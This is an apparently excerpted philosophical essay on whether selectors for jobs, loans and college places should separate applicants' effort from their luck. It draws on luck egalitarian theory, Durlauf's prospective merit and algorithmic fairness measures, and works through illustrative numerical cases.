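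Marta's bad luck still affects whether she can pay. If her father had recovered, she might look risky only because she missed a payment while he was ill. Her actual risk might then be 10 per cent, and the lender would gain by ignoring the missed payment. Arif Khan and colleagues recommend corrections of this kind for loans. They say lenders should disregard irrelevant characteristics, such as race and disability, and check that their predictions are equally accurate for different groups. Lenders can do both without treating risky borrowers as safe.

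Default would also hurt Marta. Suppose it would cost her 8,000 dollars in fees, lost savings and more expensive credit, while keeping up the payments would let her earn 1,500 dollars more from the van than it cost. If her risk of default were 10 per cent, she could expect to gain 550 dollars. At her actual risk of 25 per cent, she should expect to lose 875 dollars, so a lender that approved the loan to make up for her bad luck would probably make her worse off.

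If the van would earn her 4,000 dollars instead, she could expect to gain 1,000 dollars, twice the 500 the lender expects to lose. A luck egalitarian could reasonably want her to have that loan, but somebody would have to cover the lender's expected loss.

The lender's owners could pay this cost, but a rival that refused such loans could charge less and win away the lender's other customers. Carey, in *Justice in Hiring*, considers the same difficulty for employers and suggests regulating a whole sector at once. Regulation would stop lenders from undercutting each other, but they might all pass the cost on to borrowers. If one loan in ten were like Marta's, the other nine borrowers, including people with troubles of their own, would each pay about 56 dollars extra.

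Charging Marta for the extra risk would defeat the purpose. To break even at a 25 per cent risk of default, the lender would have to earn 1,667 dollars if she repaid, so she would pay 667 dollars more because her father was ill. The higher payments would also make her more likely to default.

Taxpayers could pay instead. If the state refunded 2,000 dollars of the lender's loss whenever someone like Marta defaulted, the lender would break even, and the state would pay an average of 500 dollars a loan. To set the refund, the state would need to know Marta's actual risk. It might do better to spend the money on a carer for her father. If that let her work enough to bring her risk below one in six, the lender would approve the loan in its own interest.

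Arif Khan and colleagues point out that a company pays the whole cost of training an employee, whereas a student shares the cost with the university by paying fees and giving up other opportunities. They think this gives universities a stronger incentive than companies to select people for their potential. Sharing the cost also means that a disadvantaged student who needs an extra year to catch up may have to pay for part of it.

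### Does the best applicant have a claim to the job?

A business can't justify every choice by pointing to what it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meritocracy* (2023) describes two applicants to a widget factory, Daryl and John. Daryl is faster, more careful and more collegial, but the factory is full of racists who would hinder his work, so he would produce fewer widgets than John. The owner could say that the factory needs whoever will produce the most. Anyone who thinks the owner should hire Daryl anyway accepts that fairness can cost a business money. A defender of the split could then ask why Daniel's employer shouldn't bear a cost too.

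One answer is that Daryl has the skill but other people's prejudice stops him from using it, whereas Daniel lacks some of the skill. This assumes that being better at a job gives someone a moral claim to it, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

The best-known argument for such a claim comes from David Miller's 1992 article "Deserving Jobs", which he reprinted with some changes in a 1999 book, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meritocracy*. Miller thinks people deserve to earn in proportion to what they contribute, and that hiring by merit does most to bring this about. Suppose the analyst's job pays $50,000 a year, and Ines's work would be worth $50,000 and Daniel's $45,000. If the company hires Daniel, he earns more than he contributes, and Ines loses the chance to earn what her work would be worth.

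As Miller argued against Rawls, Ines need not deserve her abilities to deserve a reward for using them. Miller's *In Defence of Desert* gives the example of the sprinter Usain Bolt, who deserved a gold medal for running 100 metres in 9.69 seconds, whether he owed his speed to his genes or his training. But Miller's *Meritocracy* (2025) treats hiring by merit, equality of opportunity and fair reward as connected principles. Daniel therefore seems to have a complaint on Miller's view too, but about his school rather than the company's decision.

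Carey answers that the company could hire Daniel at 45,000 dollars and raise his salary as he improved. His pay would then match his contribution even though the job had not gone to the best applicant. This answers the objection about the extra 5,000 dollars, but Ines could still say that she would have contributed more in that job than she can elsewhere. Carey would reply that matching pay to contribution may matter less than other things, such as whether another applicant can afford health care.

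George Sher offers a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He wrote that hiring by merit treats applicants as "agents whose purposeful acts can make a difference in the world", while an employer who chose by need alone would ignore what they can do. Carey thinks an employer can respect applicants' agency by recognising that they have made themselves competent, without preferring the most competent. He adds that a job helps people act on their own plans, and that the best applicant is not always the one it would help most.

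Applicants might also say that they studied hard because they expected employers to choose the best. Shlomi Segall, a luck egalitarian, replies that employers can address this expectation by announcing their rules in advance. As Carey reports, Segall also points out that the best qualified applicant may have worked less than the others. The case for separating effort from luck starts from the same observation, but Segall doesn't conclude that jobs should go to those who tried hardest.

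In *Should the best qualified be appointed?* (2012), Segall argues that the best qualified have no claim to a job and sets out a luck egalitarian alternative. Employers must not discriminate, but qualifications give nobody a claim to a job, and jobs are no more special than other goods. In a later book, *Equality and Opportunity*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that distributive justice requires using jobs to equalise people's welfare. If Ines has had a painful illness since her teens, that counts in her favour even though it never affected her score. A luck egalitarian who followed Segall would choose between Daniel and Ines by how well their lives were going overall, not by Daniel's 62 points of effort or the 90 he might have scored.

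Segall would still want hospitals to choose brain surgeons by skill. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks well-being or efficiency can require this, although justice does not. Gosseries (2012) explains in *Equality and Non-discrimination in Hiring* that Segall also allows for egalitarian reasons to hire the best. For example, if the most productive workers make food cheaper, hiring them helps the poorest people. Refusing to hire them might then be unjust to the poor without being unjust to the workers. Gosseries wonders why doing the most for the poor doesn't give a worker a claim to the job.

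The review's main complaint is that Segall weighs justice against other values only tentatively, so his theory gives little guidance on policy. This is a serious gap for an employer like the insurance company, which needs to know how much skill to give up for a given gain in equality.

Other egalitarians would face the same problem. Lippert-Rasmussen (2020) says his account of wrongful discrimination rests on welfare, priority for people who are worse off, and desert. He was explaining when discrimination is wrong, not proposing a rule for appointments, but these three considerations could support either applicant. Welfare could favour Ines, because she would give customers better service, and priority could favour Daniel, because he may be worse off. Desert could favour Ines if it depends on results and Daniel if it depends on effort. Luck egalitarians can therefore deny that the best applicant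 has a claim to the job without accepting that the applicant who would have been best has one.

### Customers, patients and the public

If the best applicant has no claim of her own to the job, the case for hiring her may depend on other people's interests. The philosopher Alan Goldman argued in 1977 that society has a right to the benefits of hiring by merit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the best applicant deserves the job partly for this reason. On this view, a hospital that chooses the weaker of two surgeons wrongs its patients. If each surgeon would do 400 operations a year, and complications follow 2 per cent of one's operations and 3 per cent of the other's, choosing the weaker surgeon leads to four more operations with complications each year.

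Carey accepts that small differences in skill may matter a lot among surgeons, but doubts that they do among mortgage brokers or car salespeople. A car buyer may even do better with a less skilled salesperson. Employers could answer that preferring the best candidates protects them from hiring someone incompetent by mistake. Carey would deal with that risk by raising the minimum standard. He makes exceptions for people on whom a great deal depends, such as a fashion company's lead designer or a teacher who is unusually good at inspiring disadvantaged pupils.

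Even Carey's position does not support hiring people because they would have been qualified in other circumstances. His minimum standard concerns what applicants can do now, so it excludes someone who would have become a competent surgeon with better schooling. Among applicants who meet the standard, he often favours a lottery, which would not require anyone to estimate effort.

*Can selecting the most qualified candidate be unfair?* (Goya-Tocchetto, Kay and Payne, 2024) reports five studies with 3,318 participants. Learning about applicants' social and economic advantages and disadvantages made participants see choosing the most qualified applicant as less fair, and increased their support for programmes to widen the range of backgrounds in organisations. These results can be reconciled with Andre's finding that most people gave little credit for work that bad luck had discouraged, because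 people can think a selection process is unfair without wanting the job to go to the person who would have won it in a fair one.

In Roemer's basketball example, the interests of the fans outweigh fairness to short players. This is a reason to exclude short players only if fans would find games less interesting with some on every team. The number of people affected also can't be the only consideration, since a brain surgeon has far fewer patients than a basketball team has fans, but each patient has much more at stake.

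Roemer's view that merit should count for more the sooner a position leads to goods or services can also apply to loans. Marta would have to start paying within weeks, and the lender would have no later chance to check whether she had become a safer borrower, so the lender should decide based on her actual risk. With a student loan, the borrower will study for several years before repaying, so the lender can reasonably consider what the student is likely to earn by then. That is a prediction about the student's future, not a claim about what she might have earned if she had been born into a different family.

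A meritocrat who objects that fairer admission leads to worse surgery assumes that lower standards at one stage spread to the next. In Roemer's version of the objection, a selective school such as the Bronx High School of Science admits many disadvantaged students, so medical schools eventually have fewer excellent applicants, and the surgery examiners have to lower the pass mark to get enough surgeons.

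Whether patients get worse surgeons depends partly on whether examiners keep the pass mark the same. Suppose 90 out of 100 medical students used to qualify, and only 80 do after the school admits more disadvantaged students. If the pass mark stays the same, patients get fewer surgeons but not worse ones. The school could restore the number to 90 by training 113 students instead of 100. Fairer admission would then require 13 extra places, which a government can pay for, but the students who failed would have spent years training without becoming surgeons.

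Roemer mentions that only ten black students passed the entrance examination for Stuyvesant, another selective New York high school, in 2020. He doubts that lower standards or crash courses for the test are the right remedy. He would prefer to help students earlier by greatly improving elementary schools and perhaps by ending family poverty and homelessness, although this would cost much more and take longer.

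Daniel is too old to benefit from a better elementary school. If every institution says that an earlier one should have helped him, he never gets help. Roemer also wants the state to compensate adults who are still disadvantaged, but that money would not get Daniel a job as an analyst.

### Rewarding the past or investing in the future

Daniel might have a better case if he stopped talking about the past. In *Retrospective Versus Prospective Meritocracy*, the economist Steven Durlauf (2026) distinguishes two ideas of merit that people often confuse. Merit is retrospective when a position is a reward for what someone has achieved or for the qualities they already have. For example, the title of world chess champion goes to whoever won. Merit is prospective when it means how much giving someone the position would contribute to the decision-maker's aims, now and later. Separating effort from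 luck is a retrospective rule by this definition, because it still treats the position as a reward, though for effort rather than results.

Durlauf explains the difference with two students and two colleges. Let f(e, c) be the skill with which a student graduates, where e is the student's skill on entry and c is the quality of the college. H stands for high and L for low. If the aim is to maximise the two students' total skill, the stronger student should go to the better college only when

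f(e_H, c_H) − f(e_H, c_L) > f(e_L, c_H) − f(e_L, c_L).

The left side is what the stronger student gains from attending the better college instead of the other one, and the right side is what the weaker student gains. The figures below are invented.

| | Skill after the better college | Skill after the other college | Gain from the better college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 90 | 80 | 10 |
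| Weaker student | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The stronger student would reach 90 at the better college and 80 at the other, while the weaker student would reach 70 at the better college and 50 at the other. The total is 140 if the stronger student goes to the better college and 150 if the weaker one does. The weaker student has more prospective merit for the place because it would add 20 to that student's result and only 10 to the stronger student's, even though the stronger student would do better at either college. If the stronger student would reach only 65 at the other college, he would gain 25 from the better one and should have the place.

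Economists call student skill and college quality complements when stronger students gain more from better colleges, and substitutes when weaker students do. Who should go to the better college also depends on the aim. A conservatory that wants to produce the greatest possible composer should take Mozart, even if someone less gifted would improve more. In the table, a planner who cared only about the single best result would send the stronger student to the better college, while one who cared most about the weaker student would send the weaker student there. Durlauf points out that each choice is efficient for its aim, so it is misleading to say in general that equality reduces efficiency.

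Schooling takes place in stages, which can strengthen the case for giving weaker students good places early on. Suppose a strong pupil would leave a good high school with a skill of 100 and a poor one with 64, while a weak pupil would leave with 49 or 16. Sending the strong pupil to the good school and the weak pupil to the poor one gives a total of 116, compared with 113 if they swap. Now suppose the better of two colleges takes whoever is stronger at eighteen, and a pupil's final result is the square root of their skill at that age, multiplied by 11 at the better college or 10 at the ordinary one. If the strong pupil went to the good high school, the two finish with 110 and 40, a total of 150. If the weak pupil went there, they finish with 88 and 70, a total of 158.

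The order changes because extra skill adds less to the final result the more skill a student already has. A weak pupil gains more from going from 16 to 49 before college than a strong pupil gains from going from 64 to 100. Durlauf concludes that the most efficient system can mix pupils of different abilities at first and sort them later. Rewarding the best pupils at every stage can produce less skill in the end, even when it would be efficient at each stage on its own.

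Prospective merit could help Daniel without anyone judging his effort. Suppose he would start at 74 and improve by six points a year, while Ines would start at 82 and improve by two. He would catch up after two years. If the company adds up their start-of-year scores, their totals are equal over five years, and Daniel's is higher over any longer period. A company whose analysts usually stay for ten years might therefore hire him in its own interest, while one whose analysts leave after three would hire Ines. Either company could also pay for his training and then lose him to a competitor.

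However, the people who would have been most qualified are not always those who will improve most. Another applicant might also have scored 74, but after an expensive education he largely ignored. If he has settled down and learns as fast as Daniel, he has the same prospective merit. Someone whose childhood illness left lasting damage might have scored 95 without it and still improve slowly. A luck egalitarian would want to help her, but an employer investing in future skill would not choose her.

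Durlauf admits that a prospective selector needs to know a great deal. A college would have to know how much each kind of student gains from attending, and he cites recent work by Zachary Bleemer and Jesse Rothstein that found little evidence on whether colleges and students are complements or substitutes. A 2011 survey of research on grouping pupils by ability also reached few general conclusions. Some critics might want selectors to go back to rewarding past results, which are easier to observe, but Durlauf thinks this too harsh because economists are developing ways to make sound decisions with little information.

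The company can at least check such predictions against how fast its analysts improve, but it can't check an estimate of what Daniel would have scored if he had grown up in Ines's house.

### Leaving luck to schools and taxes

A luck egalitarian could accept all of this by applying the principle to a society's main institutions, as Tan does, and denying that it governs individual appointments. In *A Defense of Luck Egalitarianism*, Tan adds that the principle explains why inequality matters but doesn't by itself specify how to distribute anything. If a country has no decent public schools and well-paid jobs go to the best educated, its institutions turn the luck of family background into an advantage. Tan says luck egalitarians should respond by demanding public education and other measures to equalise opportunity, but he doesn't say that each employer should discount applicants' education.

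On this view, the insurance company may hire Ines and the lender may refuse Marta, while the state finds teachers for schools like Daniel's, taxes high salaries and helps Marta look after her father. The company gets the better analyst and the lender avoids an expected loss of 500 dollars. Nobody has to work out what Daniel would have scored with a tutor or ask Kit about his father's violence. Luck egalitarians still believe that undeserved disadvantage is unjust, but they give up the last step of the argument for separating effort from luck, which goes from justice in general to how people are selected for jobs and loans.

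Institutions and appointments overlap more than this suggests. Employment law is an institution, and a legislature could use it to require every employer to separate effort from luck. A labour market that pays well for a gift for numbers also turns a natural trait into a social advantage, which is what Tan objects to. So his theory doesn't in principle rule out separating effort from luck in hiring. A luck egalitarian who wants to leave hiring alone also has to show that schools and taxes would reduce the effects of luck better than doing so would. Two reasons to think they would are the cost to lenders and employers and the difficulty of measuring effort.

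Cohen rejected the idea that justice concerns only institutions, because he thought people's choices within fair rules could also be unjust. Someone who agrees with him can't excuse the company just by saying that schools and taxes are the government's job. Tan replies that Cohen's objection comes from a general view about justice and personal choice, not from luck egalitarianism, so luck egalitarians can disagree about the company's duties without abandoning the theory.

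Taxes also can't replace everything that a job provides. Carey cites Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog, who list four benefits of work besides pay: developing skills, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. People can find these elsewhere, but Carey argues that a job is by far the easiest way to get them in societies like ours. If Ines becomes an analyst and Daniel stays at the warehouse, the state can reduce the gap in their incomes, but Daniel still won't learn the skills Ines learns at work, such as how to price insurance.

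The reply is weakest where the institutions are unjust. Clayton's *Equality, Justice and Legitimacy in Selection* (2012) defends an egalitarian view of selection that takes this into account. As Gosseries explains it, a selection procedure is fair if it serves the wider aims of equality, so its fairness depends partly on whether a system of taxes and transfers is in place. Hiring the most productive applicant may be fair in a country with good schools and generous transfers, but Daniel's schooling suggests that he may not live in such a country.

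If the state has failed Daniel, the company might have some duty to help, but hiring him for the 90 points he might have scored would be an odd way to fulfil it. The burden would fall on whichever company he happened to apply to, and his classmates who applied elsewhere would get nothing. The company could instead train people from schools like his before they applied, or pay more tax so that the state could hire teachers. Either would help more people than hiring one person would, though neither would give Daniel the job.

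## How have automated selection systems used the distinction?

A company that scores applicants by computer has to decide in advance how much allowance to make for bad luck, whereas a hiring manager can decide case by case. The company's model uses facts about each person, such as test results, years of education and postcode, to predict how well they will work or whether they will repay a loan. Someone has to choose which facts may affect the score. Luck egalitarianism seems to provide a rule for this, which is to keep the facts that reflect people's choices and drop those that reflect their luck.

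Researchers who study the fairness of such models had another reason to look to philosophy, because some of the many measures of fairness they had proposed conflict in all but rare cases, as Binns (2018) explains in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people with well-off parents, 80 of whom would repay, and 100 people with poor parents, 50 of whom would repay. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

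| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Well-off parents | Poor parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Equality of odds | Share approved among those who would repay, and among those who would default | 90% and 20% | 90% and 20% |
| Equality of accuracy | Share of applicants judged correctly | 88% | 85% |
| Predictive value parity | Share who would repay among those approved, and among those refused | 95% and 33% | 82% and 11% |

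The lender satisfies equality of odds and fails the other three measures. When the groups repay at different rates, any useful but imperfect model that satisfies equality of odds must fail statistical parity and predictive value parity. Statistics can't determine which measure the lender should satisfy, because that depends on which differences between people should matter.

Binns also uses luck egalitarianism to explain an objection to COMPAS, a program that estimates whether American defendants will reoffend. COMPAS did not use race, but it used circumstances people may not have chosen, such as coming from a family or living in a neighbourhood with a lot of crime. A luck egalitarian would object to these inputs even if they had no connection with race. But some people choose to stay in a high-crime neighbourhood to help the community, and Binns thinks they may deserve protection from the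 consequences too.

### Two conditions and four measures

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, turned the distinction into formulas. They divide a model's inputs into those for which people are accountable and those for which they are not. Following economists, they call the first kind effort, though it can include talent, and the second kind circumstance. Let F(· | c, e) be the distribution of outcomes among people with circumstance c and effort e when a selector uses a particular model. The model meets their Rawlsian condition if

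F(· | c, e) = F(· | c′, e)

for every pair of circumstances c and c′ and every level of effort e. People who made the same effort then have the same chances of each outcome. The luck egalitarian condition replaces e with π, a person's rank by effort within their type:

F(· | c, π) = F(· | c′, π).

This is Roemer's method, with chances in place of fixed outcomes.

One example treats years of education as effort and gender as circumstance. The female applicants are Alice, with five years of education, and Anna, with three. The male applicants are Bob, with five, and Ben, with seven. The Rawlsian condition requires Alice and Bob to have the same job prospects. The luck egalitarian condition instead requires Alice to have the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their gender. An employer may then give Bob a worse job than Alice, even though both studied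 for five years.

To connect these conditions with the four measures, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as u = a − d, where a is the benefit the person gets and d is the benefit their effort deserves. They use d as the measure of effort, so the Rawlsian condition requires u to have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same d. Suppose a is 1 if the lender approves an applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and that people deserve a loan exactly when they would repay it. Among those who would repay, d is 1, so u is 0 if the lender approves them and −1 if it refuses them. The distribution of u is then the same in both groups only if the lender approves the same share of the people in each group who would repay. Among those who would default, d is 0, so by the same reasoning the lender must approve the same share of them in each group. Together, these two requirements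 are equality of odds.

Other assumptions about what people get (a) and what they deserve (d) give the other measures. If everyone deserves the loan equally, the Rawlsian condition becomes statistical parity. If d is constant and a is the size of the model's error, the condition becomes equality of accuracy. This treats a mistake in someone's favour the same as a mistake against them. For predictive value parity, Heidari and colleagues switch to the luck egalitarian condition and assume that people deserve what the model predicts for them and get what actually happens. They compare this with drink-driving law, which holds drivers accountable for the risk they take whether or not they crash. The assumption suits lending poorly, because applicants get a loan from the lender, not their own repayment.

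Equality of odds also makes the strong assumption that borrowers are responsible for whether they repay. A perfect model would approve exactly the 80 and the 50 applicants who would repay, and it would fully satisfy the measure even if the 30 extra defaults among people with poor parents all happened because their families couldn't help in an emergency. A luck egalitarian would object to that gap. Heidari and colleagues warn that real outcomes may reflect past injustice, and they want anyone who uses the measure to examine the assumption first.

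The luck egalitarian derivation has another difficulty. When a model can only predict approval or refusal, Heidari and colleagues treat these as the two ranks, whereas Roemer ranks people by their position within their own group. In the example, the lender refuses the lowest 45 applicants with poor parents but only the lowest 24 with well-off parents. Two applicants who are each 40th from the bottom of their group have the same rank in Roemer's sense, but only the one with well-off parents gets a loan. With an imperfect model, predictive value parity meets Roemer's condition only if the lender also approves equal shares of both groups.

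Heidari and colleagues also propose a measure: the average advantage of the worst-off group. Unlike Roemer's usual rule, it averages over each whole group before comparing them, so it needs neither ranks nor an estimate of each person's effort. They tested it by predicting violent crime in 1,994 American communities. It gave the worst-off group more benefit on average than a rival measure did, but they had made up the formulas for benefit as an illustration.

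### Trying again after a rejection

Other researchers have applied the distinction to recourse, the steps a rejected applicant can take to reverse a decision, such as paying off a debt or raising a test score. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (Bell, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) describes two students who apply to a programme for gifted pupils. Anne just misses the cut-off and gets in on her next attempt. Dawn starts much lower, improves a great deal and still fails to get in after three more applications.

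Bell and colleagues simulated this. Each run began with 1,000 applicants, and 100 more joined in each of 20 rounds. Each round had 100 places, and applicants who missed out could raise their scores and try again. Applicants belonged to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The high scorers in both groups had the same average score, but the low scorers in the disadvantaged group started up to three standard deviations below those in the advantaged group.

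The researchers defined effort as the improvement in an applicant's score. They divided the average effort per successful reversal in the disadvantaged group by the average in the advantaged group. They also compared how many rounds applicants in each group took to succeed. The table gives averages over 100 runs in which both groups tended to improve at the same rate. In the last two columns, the selector takes the best applicants from each group in proportion to its size, much as a company would if it ranked Leila only against others of her type.

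| Starting gap (standard deviations) | Effort ratio | Extra rounds | Effort ratio, selecting within groups | Extra rounds, selecting within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.04 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.21 | 0.04 |

When the gap was largest, disadvantaged applicants who succeeded had made 1.64 times as much effort as the others and waited about a round and a half longer. Selecting within groups almost eliminated the extra wait and removed much of the extra effort. When disadvantaged applicants tended to improve twice as fast as the others, they waited no longer, but each success still took 1.61 times as much effort. Selecting within groups then raised the ratio to 1.67, although Bell and colleagues describe the result as an improvement.

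The effort ratio partly reflects the starting gap. If the cut-off is 80, someone who starts at 60 has to gain 20 points and someone who starts at 70 has to gain 10, however hard they find it. A point gained with a tutor also counts the same as a point gained alone. Anyone who wanted to reward Dawn for trying harder than Anne would still need to know how much effort each point took.

Bell and colleagues also tried an earlier method, which moves the cut-off so that rejected people in both groups are equally far from it. In one experiment, the cut-off gradually rotated until applicants had to make their records worse to get in. The researchers know of no public data on real people who followed a system's advice and applied again. American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, but a typical reason is that the applicant has too many bank cards with high balances, with no limit specified.

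### Who labels the inputs?

Heidari and colleagues need each input labelled as effort or circumstance before their formulas can be applied. They leave the labelling to experts in the field and the people affected, because they consider it outside the expertise of computer scientists. They also need a formula for d, the benefit that a given effort deserves. Applying their method therefore requires first answering the question on which Rawls, the luck egalitarians and Fishkin disagree.

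When an employer labels a column of data as effort or circumstance, the label applies to every applicant. If years of education count as effort, Miriam, who took a job to pay for her mother's medicine, seems to have made less effort than Sydney, whose rich family could support her at university. If the employer relabels education as circumstance, it ignores the work of everyone who struggled to stay in school. It could add a column for illness in the family, but Binns observes that the data usually lack the facts needed to judge responsibility, such as life experience and personal development.

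Whether a difference between applicants is attributed to circumstance or to choice can by itself decide who is selected. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) imagines a college where one group of applicants has lower SAT scores. If the college concludes that discrimination lowers this group's scores by 100 points on average, it can treat a 1,500 from the group as equal to a 1,600 from anyone else. If it attributes the difference to personal choices, it has no reason to adjust the scores. An applicant from the group with 1,500 would rank above a rival from outside it with 1,550 only if the college made the adjustment. Binns adds that people who reject the distinction between choice and circumstance may doubt that any input is free of the effects of oppression.

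In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) argue that fairness measures based on equal opportunity fit only cases where people should get what they deserve. An employment agency, for example, might instead give training to the jobseekers who need it most. They recommend separating prediction from decision, so that the agency first estimates who will stay unemployed and then chooses a rule for allocating the training. This makes the moral choice easier to see, but a rule that rewards effort would still need labels that separate effort from luck.

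### Newer measures of effort in credit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, try to measure effort directly. They start from the problem of two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder to get there. By analogy with Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, they multiply a person's disadvantage by a measure of how fast their situation has improved. For household income over four years, the formula is

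E = m × 1/(1 + exp(−A)),

where m is disadvantage and A is half the change in annual income between the second and fourth years, in units of 10,000 dollars. Their data came from a survey of 704 American households, which didn't record childhood poverty, so they estimated m from race, which they call an imperfect proxy. About 39 per cent of Black children were poor, compared with 13 per cent of white children, so m is 1 for Black respondents and one third for white respondents.

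These numbers produce strange effort scores. A white respondent whose income rose by 20,000 dollars scores 0.24, and no rise could take the score above 0.33. A Black respondent whose income stayed the same scores 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues use the scores to check whether a model makes similar predictions for people of different races who made similar efforts. But a Black respondent scores as low as a white respondent only if their income fell by about 14,000 dollars or more, so the check would compare white households with Black households in sudden difficulty. Better records of childhood poverty would remove the worst of this problem, but the formula would still count every rise in income as effort, even one caused by an oil boom.

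Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 149 American graduates, who compared pairs of households by income or pairs of defendants by arrests. Participants' ratings of how different two households were overall correlated more closely with the perceived difference in income trends (0.79) than in total income (0.65). People evidently care about the direction of someone's record, but the participants may not have been rewarding effort, since a rising income is also a reason to expect repayment.

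Measures based on recourse assess what a rejected applicant would have to do in the future to be approved. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) defines effort this way, as the lowest cost of the changes needed. Nguyen and colleagues object to such measures because the result changes whenever the lender changes its model, even though the person's history stays the same.

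Suppose a loan applicant is 10 points short. Each step up in income adds 3 points, each step down in debt adds 4, and the two kinds of step are equally difficult. Fang and colleagues combine the steps as one would measure a diagonal, so x steps in income and y steps in debt take √(x² + y²) units of effort. The easiest way to gain 10 points is to take 1.2 steps in income and 1.6 in debt, for an effort of 2. If the lender decides that applicants can't change their incomes, the applicant needs 2.5 steps in debt, and the measured effort rises to 2.5 even though only the lender's label for income has changed.

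Fang and colleagues tested the measure on 9,195 American mortgages. All the borrowers had received loans, so the "rejected" applicants are people the model would have refused. Rejected women needed more effort than rejected men even when the model approved women and men at almost equal rates, though the difference varied widely between runs. Training the model to reduce the gap cut it by about 60 per cent with little loss of accuracy. Another version of the method accounts for changes that cause other changes, such as a higher income lowering the ratio of debt to income. It cut the gap by more than 90 per cent but increased the lender's expected losses.

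This measure doesn't require the lender to find out how hard anyone has tried, and Fang and colleagues don't use it to give credit for past effort. They also accept that a gap between groups doesn't prove unfairness, because one group may be further from approval for reasons that affect repayment. But the lender still has to decide which inputs an applicant can change. Fang and colleagues treat income, credit score and the number of borrowers as changeable, and the interest rate and the purpose of the loan as fixed.

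The problem with these labels is clear from the advice based on them for one rejected applicant, who earns $92,000 a year. One plan is to earn about $7,000 more, raise the credit score by 14 points, reduce debt relative to income, borrow slightly less and find a second person to share the loan. All five plans include a second borrower. Someone with a well-paid spouse might find one quickly, but Marta, who looks after a father with dementia, may have nobody to ask. Fang and colleagues would let applicants specify how hard each change would be for them when the system draws up such plans, so Marta could say that earning more is especially hard. If the lender used her answer to judge whether its model was fair, it would have to decide whether to believe her.

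## What can selectors do without splitting qualifications?

A lender that doesn't want to judge what Marta says about her father, or an employer that doesn't want to ask Kit about his father, can still check that its tests are accurate, draw lots among everyone who is good enough, or take the best people from each school. It can also try to reduce how much depends on its decision.

### Checking the test

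The insurance company could follow up the analysts it hires to check whether its test is equally accurate for different groups, as Arif Khan and colleagues recommend for loans. Suppose analysts who had private tuition and scored 82 perform only as well as untutored analysts who scored 77. The company should then treat Ines's 82 as 77, which still beats Daniel's 74. If the test instead overrated tutored people by ten points, her score would count as 72, and the company should hire Daniel because he would probably be the better analyst.

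To decide how many points to take off Ines's score, the company only has to find out how well people with her score and schooling do the job. It can then test its estimate on next year's recruits. An employer who separated effort from luck would also take points off, but it would have to work out how many of them came from her tutor.

Institutions don't always wait for evidence that a test works. Priest (2026), in *Conservative-favored college entrance exams allowed in Texas*, says the state may expand use of the Classical Learning Test, although a new report found less evidence that it predicts success at college than there is for the older SAT or ACT. The newer test may be just as accurate, but a university that relies on it has less evidence that it is.

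This kind of check is only as reliable as its measure of performance. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an American algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using their past health costs to predict their needs. The health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated black patients' needs. Similarly, if prejudiced managers rate the company's analysts, a test could predict the ratings well but the quality of the work poorly. The company also never learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

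Arif Khan and colleagues also want selectors to drop irrelevant criteria. They praise laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records at the first stage of hiring. The benefit is disputed, because an employer who can't see the records may guess at them from an applicant's race. Software can make similar guesses. A program that reads social media could infer a disability from the groups someone belongs to, which would give disabled people a reason to avoid those groups.

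It can also be hard to say what is irrelevant. Arif Khan and colleagues list credit history as irrelevant to hiring, and New York City restricts its use. But Jain and colleagues mention a strong correlation between credit scores and job performance. If that is right, a good credit record is a qualification, and the city's restriction makes hiring somewhat less accurate. Lawmakers might have a good reason for the restriction that is unrelated to relevance, such as preventing someone from being refused a loan, a flat and a job because of one old debt.

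None of this requires a selector to judge effort or luck, but it also doesn't help the poor families in Williams's warrior society, whose children really are weaker on the day of the contest.

### Drawing lots above a threshold

A selector who objects to that result can stop looking for the best applicant. In one of Arif Khan and colleagues' examples, a law firm decides that its paralegals need to be trained and certified. It draws lots among the applicants who meet that standard to decide whom to interview, and expects to train the people it hires. In another, a software company ignores degrees, gives all its applicants a short task to do at home, and draws lots among those who complete it. Both firms are imaginary, so the examples aren't evidence of how well the people chosen would perform.

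How much skill an employer can expect to lose by drawing lots depends on where it sets the pass mark. Suppose the insurance company sets it at 70, and 20 people pass with an average score of 76. Ines has the highest score, 82. If the company draws lots, each of the 20 has a 5 per cent chance of the job, and the company can expect to lose six points compared with hiring Ines. Raising the pass mark to 74 might leave 12 people with an average of 79. That would reduce the expected loss to three points and raise Daniel's chance to about 8 per cent, but a pass mark of 75 would exclude him.

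Drawing lots loses less accuracy when the scores are close, because no test can reliably rank similar applicants. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of four points, as in the earlier example, an applicant who scores two points higher than another is actually better only about 64 per cent of the time.

A luck egalitarian could object that the draw replaces one kind of luck with another. The draw also ignores all effort above the pass mark, so someone who prepared for years has the same chance as someone who barely tried. In its favour, a fair draw gives rich and poor applicants the same odds among those who pass, and losing one draw doesn't make a person less likely to win the next. But the pass mark can still favour rich applicants. If 15 of the 20 people who reach it come from well-off families, there is a three in four chance that the job will go to someone from a well-off family.

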